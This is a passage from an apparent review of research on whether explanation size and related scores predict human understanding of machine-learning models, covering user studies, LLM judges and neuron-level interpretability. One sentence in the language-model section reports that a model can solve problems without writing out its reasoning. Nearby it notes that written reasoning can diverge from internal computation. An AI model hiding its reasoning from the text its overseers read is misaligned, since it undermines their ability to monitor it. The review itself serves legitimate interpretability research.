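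The same approach can take account of what readers expect. In coding theory, a message with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so expected messages are short. If a neurologist is 95% sure that not knowing the date is a sign of impairment, giving the direction of that condition takes 0.07 bits if it matches the expectation and 4.3 bits if it contradicts it. At that rate, the directions of the four conditions in the dementia list that point the wrong way take about 17 bits in total. The directions of five conditions that all point the expected way would take less than half a bit in total.

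The shortest explanation isn't always the best, because a reader learns nothing from an explanation that takes no bits given what they already know. Pazzani and colleagues accept that violating a reader's expectations could lead to new insights, and would tolerate violations that were necessary for accuracy.

Finding out what K contains is difficult in practice because it requires human subjects. But a researcher could test once which of a field's terms a group of readers knows and use the result for every explanation in that field, which is much less work than testing each explanation separately.

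### Why experimenters choose aliens and animals

Laboratory studies usually try to remove differences in knowledge, as Lage and colleagues did with their aliens and Slack and colleagues with artificial data. Piltaver and colleagues instead chose a subject that everybody knows, animals, which requires only elementary knowledge. They required that all participants understand how the features relate to the classes and that none have a significant advantage. The subject also had to be rich enough for trees of many sizes and interesting enough to keep people motivated.

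Such choices make sense because if some participants knew the subject much better than others, their answers would vary for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Those who knew it well might also answer correctly without reading the explanation. Using animals does more to reduce the variation than to prevent participants from answering without reading. A participant who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree, which may have contributed to the near-perfect accuracy in the later classification task. But participants took longer when the answer was deeper in the tree, so they can't have relied on their knowledge alone.

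An experiment that keeps knowledge constant cannot measure how much knowledge matters. The alien studies show how much an extra line or a new concept slows a reader who knows nothing about the subject. They don't show how much time a well-informed reader would save, or whether the extra line would slow that reader at all. Named concepts slowed the readers in these studies, for example, but the name "SIRS criteria" could save a clinician time.

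Researchers who use realistic data also adjust the subject to suit their participants. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used data about loans secured on people's homes, but presented the task as an application for a higher credit card limit because that was more familiar to its participants. This makes the test of the explanations fairer, but the results apply to people given a familiar version of the problem.

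### Experts and novices with the same explanation

Comparing experts with novices is the most direct way to study the effect of prior knowledge, but there is little recent evidence. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) had three specialists use a program that shows rules and feature attributions for the same model side by side. The specialists found it helpful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in the predictions, but the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

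This kind of background might help with reading the display, which is a grid with one row per feature and one column per range of values. The colour of a cell gives the average attribution, and a square inside it shows how many rules use that range. A large square doesn't mean the range has a large effect on the output, because the number of rules doesn't depend on how many cases they apply to. A weather expert has no special reason to know this. But the comparison depends on a single person, who may have differed from the other two in many ways.

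This was a difference in knowledge about explanations rather than the subject. The same is true of the people with a doctorate in data mining who did better than students with the animal trees. They hardly knew more about animals, but they had read many trees. An expert on the subject can therefore be a novice at reading the explanation. Allahyari and Lavesson use "background knowledge" to mean only knowledge of the subject.

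Comparisons between existing groups have a further weakness because experts and novices also differ in age, education and motivation. A larger sample would not remove these differences. Experimenters could avoid them by teaching the subject to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

### What readers add for themselves

Background knowledge can also mislead. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about three explanations of the credit card model: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a curve showing how an applicant's score would change with one feature if the others stayed the same. When participants looked for information that an explanation contained, they generally interpreted it correctly. When the information was missing, they often failed to notice and worked out an answer from plausible but unfounded assumptions about how the explanation worked. For instance,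 some used the curves to judge how important a feature was, which the curves are not designed to show.

Giving participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that also told users when a conclusion went beyond what their current explanation could support. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising such conclusions.

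These participants seem to have lacked knowledge about explanation methods rather than about credit. But training doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since the paper cites earlier research that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. Knowledge of the subject can also lead people to misread an explanation. The child-welfare screener who wondered how missing birth dates could protect a child had read a statistical pattern as a statement about causes.

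Short explanations are particularly at risk of being misapplied. A writer who replaces the four tests with "SIRS criteria" relies on the reader to supply the same definition. A clinician who misremembers one threshold will apply the rule wrongly, and nothing in the text will reveal the mistake.

Experts may do worse than novices on forward simulation when the model contradicts what they know. For example, the first dementia list classifies as normal a patient who has eight years of education and knows neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. A lay reader who follows the rules literally will predict that output, while a neurologist reading quickly might answer "impaired". By the definition of comprehensibility used here, the list would then be less comprehensible to the expert.

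### Studies that varied both

Testing whether knowledge outweighs size requires an experiment that varies the two independently and compares their effects. None of the studies above does this fully. Allahyari and Lavesson varied the models' size and subject, but assumed what the students knew and measured only their preferences. Pazzani and colleagues compared the two influences on the same ratings, but deliberately varied only the agreement with medical knowledge.

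Schmid and colleagues' experiment on family relations varied both the names and the length of the definitions and tested whether people could apply them. Familiar names seemed to help more than brevity did. However, the shorter definitions contained an extra meaningless term, which may have cancelled out the benefit of brevity.

*The influence of prior knowledge on concept acquisition* (Pazzani, 1991) found that prior knowledge outweighed a rule's logical form in how easily people learned it. People saw pictures of someone doing something to a balloon and had to learn which pictures belonged to a category. Some were told that the category was balloons that would inflate, and others were given only the meaningless label "Alpha". Those given the meaningless label learned a rule with "and" (the balloon is small and yellow) more easily than one with "or" (the person is an adult or has stretched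 the balloon). Those told about inflation learned the "or" rule more easily, because people know that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate. But both groups learned from examples and did not read an explanation, and the rules differed in form rather than length.

Whether knowledge "matters more" also depends on how far each factor varies. The neurologists read lists of four or five conditions, and within that range size plausibly hardly mattered to them. One of the rule sets that Vilone and Longo extracted from a neural network has about 19,000 conditions in total. No expert could keep track of that many, even if every condition fit what the expert expected.

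The size of an explanation still has an effect among readers with the same knowledge. The people who read about aliens all knew equally little about them, and extra lines slowed them down. Knowledge lets readers group information into larger units, but they can still handle only so many units at once. Even the chess master, who saw the board in familiar groups, could rebuild only part of a position after viewing it for five seconds.

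## Do computed scores agree with what people understand?

Researchers can check a proxy by calculating it for many explanations, asking people about the same explanations, and comparing the results. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) did this for counterfactual explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*

### Seven scores and 167 readers

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000, a debt of $8,000 and no missed payments. One counterfactual explanation lowers her debt to $4,000. Another lowers her debt and also raises her income to $45,000. Liedeker and colleagues calculated seven common scores for such explanations:

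- Sparsity is the number of features that change, so it is 1 for the first explanation and 2 for the second.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes, after putting all features on the same scale.
- Closeness is the average distance from the changed case to the five most similar cases in the training data.
- Diversity is how independent the changed features are of one another.
- The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the new output.
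- The trust score compares the changed case's distance to other classes with its distance to the class it now belongs to.
- Completeness is the share of the five most important features' total importance that belongs to the features that change.

Liedeker and colleagues picked 85 explanations for models that identify poisonous mushrooms, levels of obesity and heart disease. Each of 167 participants saw 12 of them and rated, from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), whether the model's output was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

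Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven scores, including sparsity, had almost no correlation with this average (between -0.1 and 0.1). The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

The results for single datasets were stronger but inconsistent. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings (0.38 to 0.64 in size). For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). No score correlated significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few, small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings, but 1 was the best answer on their scale and they don't mention reversing it, so people may have preferred the opposite. In either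 case, the correlations for diversity have opposite signs in the two datasets, although the same people rated both.

Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five types of predictive model. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best type. In one of the more successful cases, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and reached 0.33. Adding more scores made the predictions worse. Even 0.33 is probably too optimistic, because the best of 127 results is likely to be partly luck.

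The negative values are weaker evidence than they look. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and a linear model trained on so few examples can fail even if some of its seven inputs are useful. The study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a usable proxy should have a correlation that large. But all the explanations came from one method, and their ratings differed little (the quality score averaged 2.10, with a standard deviation of 0.22). Individual participants also disagreed a lot, which limits how well any score could match their ratings. Since nobody had to use an explanation, the study measured perceived quality rather than comprehension.

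*Clarity* (2026) reports a more favourable result for image models that first detect concepts and then use them to choose a class. Sparsity correlated with people's trust at 0.63, and a score combining sparsity, precision and accuracy correlated at 0.97. However, precision alone reached 0.94, so the other two parts added little. The p-value for sparsity was 0.09, which a correlation of 0.63 would give with only eight data points. These correlations are also with trust, which is different from understanding.

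Measures of complexity don't all agree with one another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared four of them on explanations of models that read documents. Three had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 with each other. The fourth, effective complexity, is the number of top-ranked features needed to keep the error low, and it had little or no correlation with the rest, so the four can't all be good proxies for how well people understand an explanation.

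### Explanations that highlight the wrong place

Researchers also usually calculate fidelity without involving readers, assuming that more faithful explanations help people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people and six methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Participants studied examples of a model's outputs and then predicted its output for new images. The researchers divided the accuracy of participants who had studied with explanations by that of participants who had studied without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

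Grad-CAM scored 1.34, the best of the six methods, when the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. It scored 0.90, the worst, on a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. None of the fidelity metrics predicted when a method would help. Measures of the highlighting's visual complexity predicted failures better, so complexity may be a useful warning sign for images. But the six methods differed in many ways, so it is hard to say what caused the failures.

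Gregor Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by changing only the fidelity. They showed 200 people curves with random ups and downs, each with an added peak or valley somewhere. A simulated AI put curves with the peak in class A and curves with the valley in class B. A coloured band marked the part of the curve the AI had used, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Some participants saw the band in the right place. For others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's class for 20 more.

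| Overlap | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The bands looked alike in all four groups, so a measure of size would give every group the same score, even though accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

Fidelity was also an imprecise guide to understanding. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. There was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Participants given fully correct explanations were also split in a way the averages don't show: 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Nobody got above 75% when the overlap was 70% or 55%, so improving an explanation method from 55% to 70%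 on this scale might help no one. Real explanations can be wrong in more complicated ways than a misplaced band, so the exact threshold probably won't carry over to other tasks.

Some people predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. Of the 23 with high scores at full fidelity, 12 correctly said that the AI looked for peaks or valleys, nine named something else, such as a trend, and two gave no pattern. Those who didn't name the right pattern may have struggled to put it into words, or they may have learned to use the band without working out the AI's rule. Conversely, at 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted fewer than 80% of the classes correctly.

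### The same explanations, a harder case

How well people do also depends on the case they are asked about. A model's decision boundary separates inputs that get different outputs. In the loan model, an applicant with few missed payments, a high debt and an income of $39,900 is just on the wrong side of it. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature attributions are harder to use near such a boundary.

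Jalali and colleagues used a model that sorted homes in Boston into three price classes using five features. They called the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their assumptions about names such as "crime rate" instead of reading the explanation. The 46 participants, who had experience in data science, saw attributions from either LIME or SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They studied three explained examples of low-priced homes, then answered questions about how the features affected the model's predictions for two new homes, one far from the decision boundary and one near it.

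With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 points for the home far from the boundary to 5.55 for the one near it. With LIME, the score did not change significantly (5.42 and 6.0). Counting features or bars can't reveal the drop, because participants used the same three explanations for both homes. The score may have dropped because features near a boundary push the output in different directions with similar strength, which makes their effects harder to judge. But there was only one home of each kind, so some other difference between the two may have caused the drop.

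Later in the study, participants saw more explanations of cases near the boundary, including some that the model had misclassified. Correct predictions rose from 20 to 31 out of 48 with LIME and from 15 to 23 out of 44 with SHAP. The extra material therefore seems to have helped, which is not what we would expect if shorter explanations were better. Some of the gain could have come from practice, since participants answered the same questions about the same homes twice.

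### How often researchers check

Studies that compare computed scores with what people understand are rare because most research on explanation methods doesn't involve people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences. A third offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field. The share of papers with user studies stayed near 20% throughout the period.

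A newer survey of machine-learning papers, *Position* (2026), found that 11% included user studies, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and about 17% proposed new metrics. This doesn't prove that user studies have become rarer since the earlier review, because a language model classified the papers and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Suh and colleagues reported a figure of 0.7% and argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

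Existing user studies often leave out details about their participants. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some of the others tested only two or three experts. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, of which 57 reported what participants knew about the subject and 34 reported what they knew about AI.

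Some researchers defend computed scores by arguing that participants in user studies favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that better reflect the model. This is a good reason not to measure fidelity by asking people, but a claim that people understand an explanation still has to be tested with people. Nauta and colleagues see the most promise in using quality scores as targets when training a model, which would make any fault in the scores more serious.

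### What a small explanation leaves out

An algorithm that minimises a count, such as the number of rules, removes the parts of an explanation that affect accuracy least, and these often matter only in rare cases. Suppose that 1% of loan applicants have missed three or more payments, and that the algorithm will accept one percentage point of extra error for each rule it removes. Deleting the rule about missed payments changes the output for 0.7% of applicants, so the algorithm deletes it. The shorter list has a fidelity of 99.3%. But the lender refuses everyone with three or more missed payments, and the list wrongly predicts approval for 70% of them and doesn't contain the reason they were refused.

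*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of this loss in rare cases, and that a stronger penalty on size can make an explanation look cleaner while making it less faithful. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) argues that an incomplete explanation can still be more useful than a complete one if people understand it properly, since too much detail can give them a false sense of comprehension. To understand it properly, readers need to recognise what it leaves out.

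Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether computed scores agree with what people understand. Their 200 participants, mostly people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. All four were faithful to the model. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation confirmed or contradicted, and another that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of how important each feature is doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the risk.

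| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of outputs for two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance of every feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression results.)

The map and the counterfactual each involved two features, but people did far better on questions about information stated in the map than on questions about the counterfactual. The number of features therefore didn't determine how well people understood an explanation, although the questions differed and may not have been equally hard.

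In the study by Xuan and colleagues, understanding what an explanation stated didn't protect readers from reading too much into it. People who did well on the stated information did no better on the unstated information. For feature importance and the whole model, those who drew an unfounded conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly saw that they couldn't draw one. The evidence is more mixed for the study's conclusion that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead. People were significantly better at recognising the limits of counterfactuals than of the other three explanations. But the whole model was the hardest to understand, and people misjudged its limits about as often as those of the two easy explanations.

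A conversation might prevent some of these mistakes because it lets people ask questions, which a printed explanation does not. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that in the music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, accurate but incomplete explanations led people to ask for more clarification.

### Performance, time and ratings

Whether a proxy seems to work depends on what researchers compare it with, and self-ratings are the least reliable standard. In the experiment with the coloured bands, 59% of people with fully correct explanations said they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of those with the worst explanations, who predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanation was fully correct, and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise. In the housing study, 15 of the 20 people asked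 said the home far from the boundary was harder, but none of the 15 answered the questions about the nearer one correctly. The Feature Understandability Scale also relies on self-assessment.

An explanation is especially likely to beat no explanation when the measure is user satisfaction. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that teaches chess to argue that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are good.

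Taking longer can be a sign of careful reading or of overload. Among people who used LIME in the housing study, those who took longer got higher scores, probably because they read more carefully. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), extra time was a sign of overload. Participants predicted what a game-playing program would do next, with one of two kinds of explanation, both or neither. Having both always delayed people by more than the sum of the delays that each kind caused by itself. At three of the decisions, people with both also predicted worst, while people with no explanation predicted best. A count that adds up the parts of an explanation would underestimate this burden.

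Performance on a task is the best evidence of understanding, but only for that task. In the experiments on apartment prices, for instance, people who could see the model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes, even when they could predict its outputs well.

### What a validated proxy would have to show

Anyone who claims that a proxy works should therefore name the outcome it predicts, the readers it applies to and the range of values that researchers tested. For example, the alien experiments support the claim that lay readers who have passed a practice test take about a second longer for each extra line, between two and ten lines. A hospital can't use this result to predict how many mistakes its doctors will make with 50 rules.

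Baer and colleagues suggest using their design for other properties, such as sparsity. An experimenter would vary the size of an explanation in controlled steps and keep everything else the same. The main difficulty is that shortening an explanation usually changes its fidelity. One solution is to write the same model at several sizes, for example by reordering the loan tree's questions, so that every version gives the same outputs.

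The proxy would then have to predict results for new explanations and new readers. Testing this requires more explanations than most studies have used. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset to reliably detect a combination of scores that accounts for 15% of the variation in ratings. Researchers would also have to test what participants know about the subject, since a count that predicts results for novices may not predict them for experts.

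Results from one part of a score's range may not hold in another. In the experiment with the coloured bands, results differed between 70% and 100% fidelity but not between 55% and 70%. The number of rules could have a similar threshold, where readers give up and adding more rules makes no difference. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models standing in for human readers can predict a model's output without using the explanation, so they need the same checks.

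## Do these measures carry over to language models?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its calculation has far too many steps to write out as rules, so researchers explain its outputs by asking the model to give its reasons in words or by describing the parts of the network that produced the output. Researchers can measure the size of both kinds of explanation, but most of the evidence on how size affects readers comes from explanations made of rules, trees and weights.

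### Longer texts and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions together with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared people's confidence with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model gave its own answer. Their measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

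calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group. Suppose people are 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% sure of another 40, of which 20 are right. They are overconfident by 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

With the models' ordinary explanations, the error was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If longer explanations raised confidence by five points for both groups in the example, the error would rise from 0.13 to 0.18.

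Some people also preferred longer rules in the experiments on plausibility, but the two rules in a pair were usually about equally good, so a wrong preference did little harm. With language models, extra confidence can lead people to act on a wrong answer. Changing the wording of the explanations worked better than adding text. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, for example by including expressions of doubt, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

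The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. If a model is right 97% of the time, people can overestimate its average accuracy by at most three percentage points, so length probably does less harm on questions that newer models nearly always get right. The study measured how much people trusted the answers, so it doesn't show whether they understood the longer explanations better.

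### What a readability formula measures

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. One of the best known is Rudolf Flesch's reading ease score from 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text, and plain English usually scores between 60 and 70. Suppose a language model explains a lender's decision in one sentence: "We refused the loan because your income is low and your debt is high." The sentence has 14 words and 17 syllables, so the score is 206.835 − 14.21 − 102.73, or about 90.

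| Explanation | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We refused the loan because your income is low and your debt is high. | 14 | 17 | 90 |
| We refused the loan because your income is high and your debt is low. | 14 | 17 | 90 |
| We refused the loan because q is low and p is high. | 12 | 14 | 96 |

The second explanation makes no sense, but it gets the same score as the first because it contains the same words. The third gets the best score, although no applicant could know what q and p are. The formula also treats short words as easy and long words as hard, whether or not people know them. "Application" has four syllables and "lien" has at most two, but more borrowers understand "application".

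Readability is also a different proxy from length. The formula uses averages, so a hundred sentences like the first would also score 90. A model trained to write readable explanations could therefore still write long ones made of short sentences.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a second language model to grade explanations, because it can assess meaning as well as length. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify pictures of objects, textures, flowers and pets after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. The models explained their choices in free text, as a list of visible features, as if–then rules, or as axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes. GPT-5-thinking-mini graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including comprehensibility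 (whether an explanation was readable and accessible to non-experts), conciseness, and groundedness (whether it mentioned everything important in the picture).

| Format | Conciseness | Comprehensibility | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 4.81 | 4.95 | 3.62 |
| Feature list | 4.97 | 4.99 | 3.62 |
| If–then rules | 4.95 | 4.92 | 3.70 |
| Logic axioms | 4.94 | 3.97 | 2.31 |

The axioms were about as concise as the rules, but the judge graded them almost a point lower on comprehensibility and much lower on completeness. Free text was the least concise format and one of the most comprehensible. So even by the judge's grades, conciseness is a poor proxy for comprehensibility. The comprehensibility grades for the other three formats are all so close to 5 that they do little to distinguish the formats.

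To check the judge, three researchers graded 192 of the trials on the same scales. The rank correlation between the judge's grades and the researchers' average was above 0.60 on six of the nine scales. The agreement is decent, but researchers can't easily tell what non-experts can follow. Agreement on a grade also doesn't show that anybody could use the explanation to predict the model's next answer.

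Model judges may prefer longer answers, as people do. Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by padding answers that contained lists with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in only 9%. The bias depends on the judge, so researchers need to check each new one for it. A judge asked to predict an output may also do so without using the explanation, as the previous section mentioned.

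Unlike the loan model, a language model may also give a different answer when it is asked for an explanation, or for one in a different format. In the picture experiment, accuracy fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% with logic axioms. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%.

A well-written text may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models' written reasoning can differ from their internal computation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Measuring a text's length or readability cannot reveal reasoning that the text leaves out, which is one reason to examine the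 network itself.

### Neurons as original features

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces one number, its activation, for each token. It is the nearest equivalent of an original feature, because it is part of the network as trained. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began to construct features that would be easier to interpret. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity at one point in the model into a few active parts. It rebuilds the activity x as

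x̂ = b + Σ hᵢ × dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, or pattern of activity, hᵢ is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers interpret the values of h in place of the original activity. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ hᵢ

with no hᵢ below zero. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second keeps most directions inactive.

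The comparison with original and constructed features is imperfect. People record a patient's weight because it means something to them, but nobody chose what a neuron would represent. A neuron therefore has no name until someone studies it, and neither does a direction. Directions are also less faithful, because x̂ only approximates x and the difference is left unexplained.

Early evidence strongly favoured the constructed features. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a human rater scored neurons and directions from a one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric. The median score was 12 for directions and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis. But the rubric measured how confident and consistent the rater's interpretation was, which is closer to plausibility than to comprehensibility. Later work also found that autoencoders trained on random-weight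 networks, which have learned nothing, can produce directions that look interpretable.

### Counting bits and parts

The usual measure of size for a sparse autoencoder is the number of active directions, which can be reduced by adding more directions. In the extreme, every training text could have its own direction. Only one direction would then be active at a time, but the autoencoder would have memorised the data.

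*Interpretability as Compression* (Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, 2024) proposes description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, as a better score. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 directions, of which 50 are active for one token. Naming a direction takes 14 bits. If recording its strength takes eight more, the token needs 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. If a wider autoencoder has 1,048,576 directions, of which 45 are active, naming each one takes 20 bits, and the description grows to 45 × 28 = 1,260 bits even though fewer directions are active.

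On images of handwritten digits, directions that represent line segments scored better than directions that represent whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. Ayonrinde and colleagues also required that a reader be able to understand each direction separately and add up the results. Decision sets have the same advantage over decision lists, because a reader can understand each rule separately.

The calculation assumes the reader already knows what every direction means. If each definition takes 100 bits, a reader who knows none of the definitions needs 5,000 bits for the 50 active directions, on top of the 1,100 bits for the activity itself. As with the SIRS criteria, the definitions matter less if the reader sees the same directions repeatedly.

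Researchers also count the parts of a circuit, which is the set of internal parts and connections behind one behaviour, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural subject. They rank the parts by their estimated effect on the output, keep the top ones and switch off the rest. A circuit's faithfulness is then

(score with the circuit − score with every part off) / (score of the whole model − score with every part off)

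If the whole model favours the right verb by 4.0 points, the circuit by 3.6 and the model with every part off by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%. Circuit size is the smallest number of parts that reaches a chosen faithfulness. It works like the effective complexity of a feature attribution and has the same weakness of depending on the chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold gives a larger circuit.

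Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons are no larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Constructed features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, were supposed to make circuits smaller. If they don't, the remaining argument for them is that each one is easier to understand than a neuron.

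### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire challenged that argument too, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence against neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

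Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

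Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending to neighbouring concepts during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

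Cammarata warns that the 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who knows the period will see one theme, while another reader may see three. The estimate therefore depends partly on the reader's background knowledge, as does any judgment of whether an explanation makes sense.

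A companion study tested short descriptions of neurons more strictly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A research agent wrote a description of each neuron it studied, and a judge model used it in forward simulation:

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
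- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with, say, Colorado, so even a vague description would do well. The second is much harder and gives good evidence that the descriptions are informative. But the reader was a language model, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. Switching off the weakest 92.2% increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%.

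Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name, and without it the two cases look like an arbitrary mixture.

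Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons represent only one concept. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of one fact may therefore be long even if every part of it is readable.

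*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

### A smaller share but a larger number

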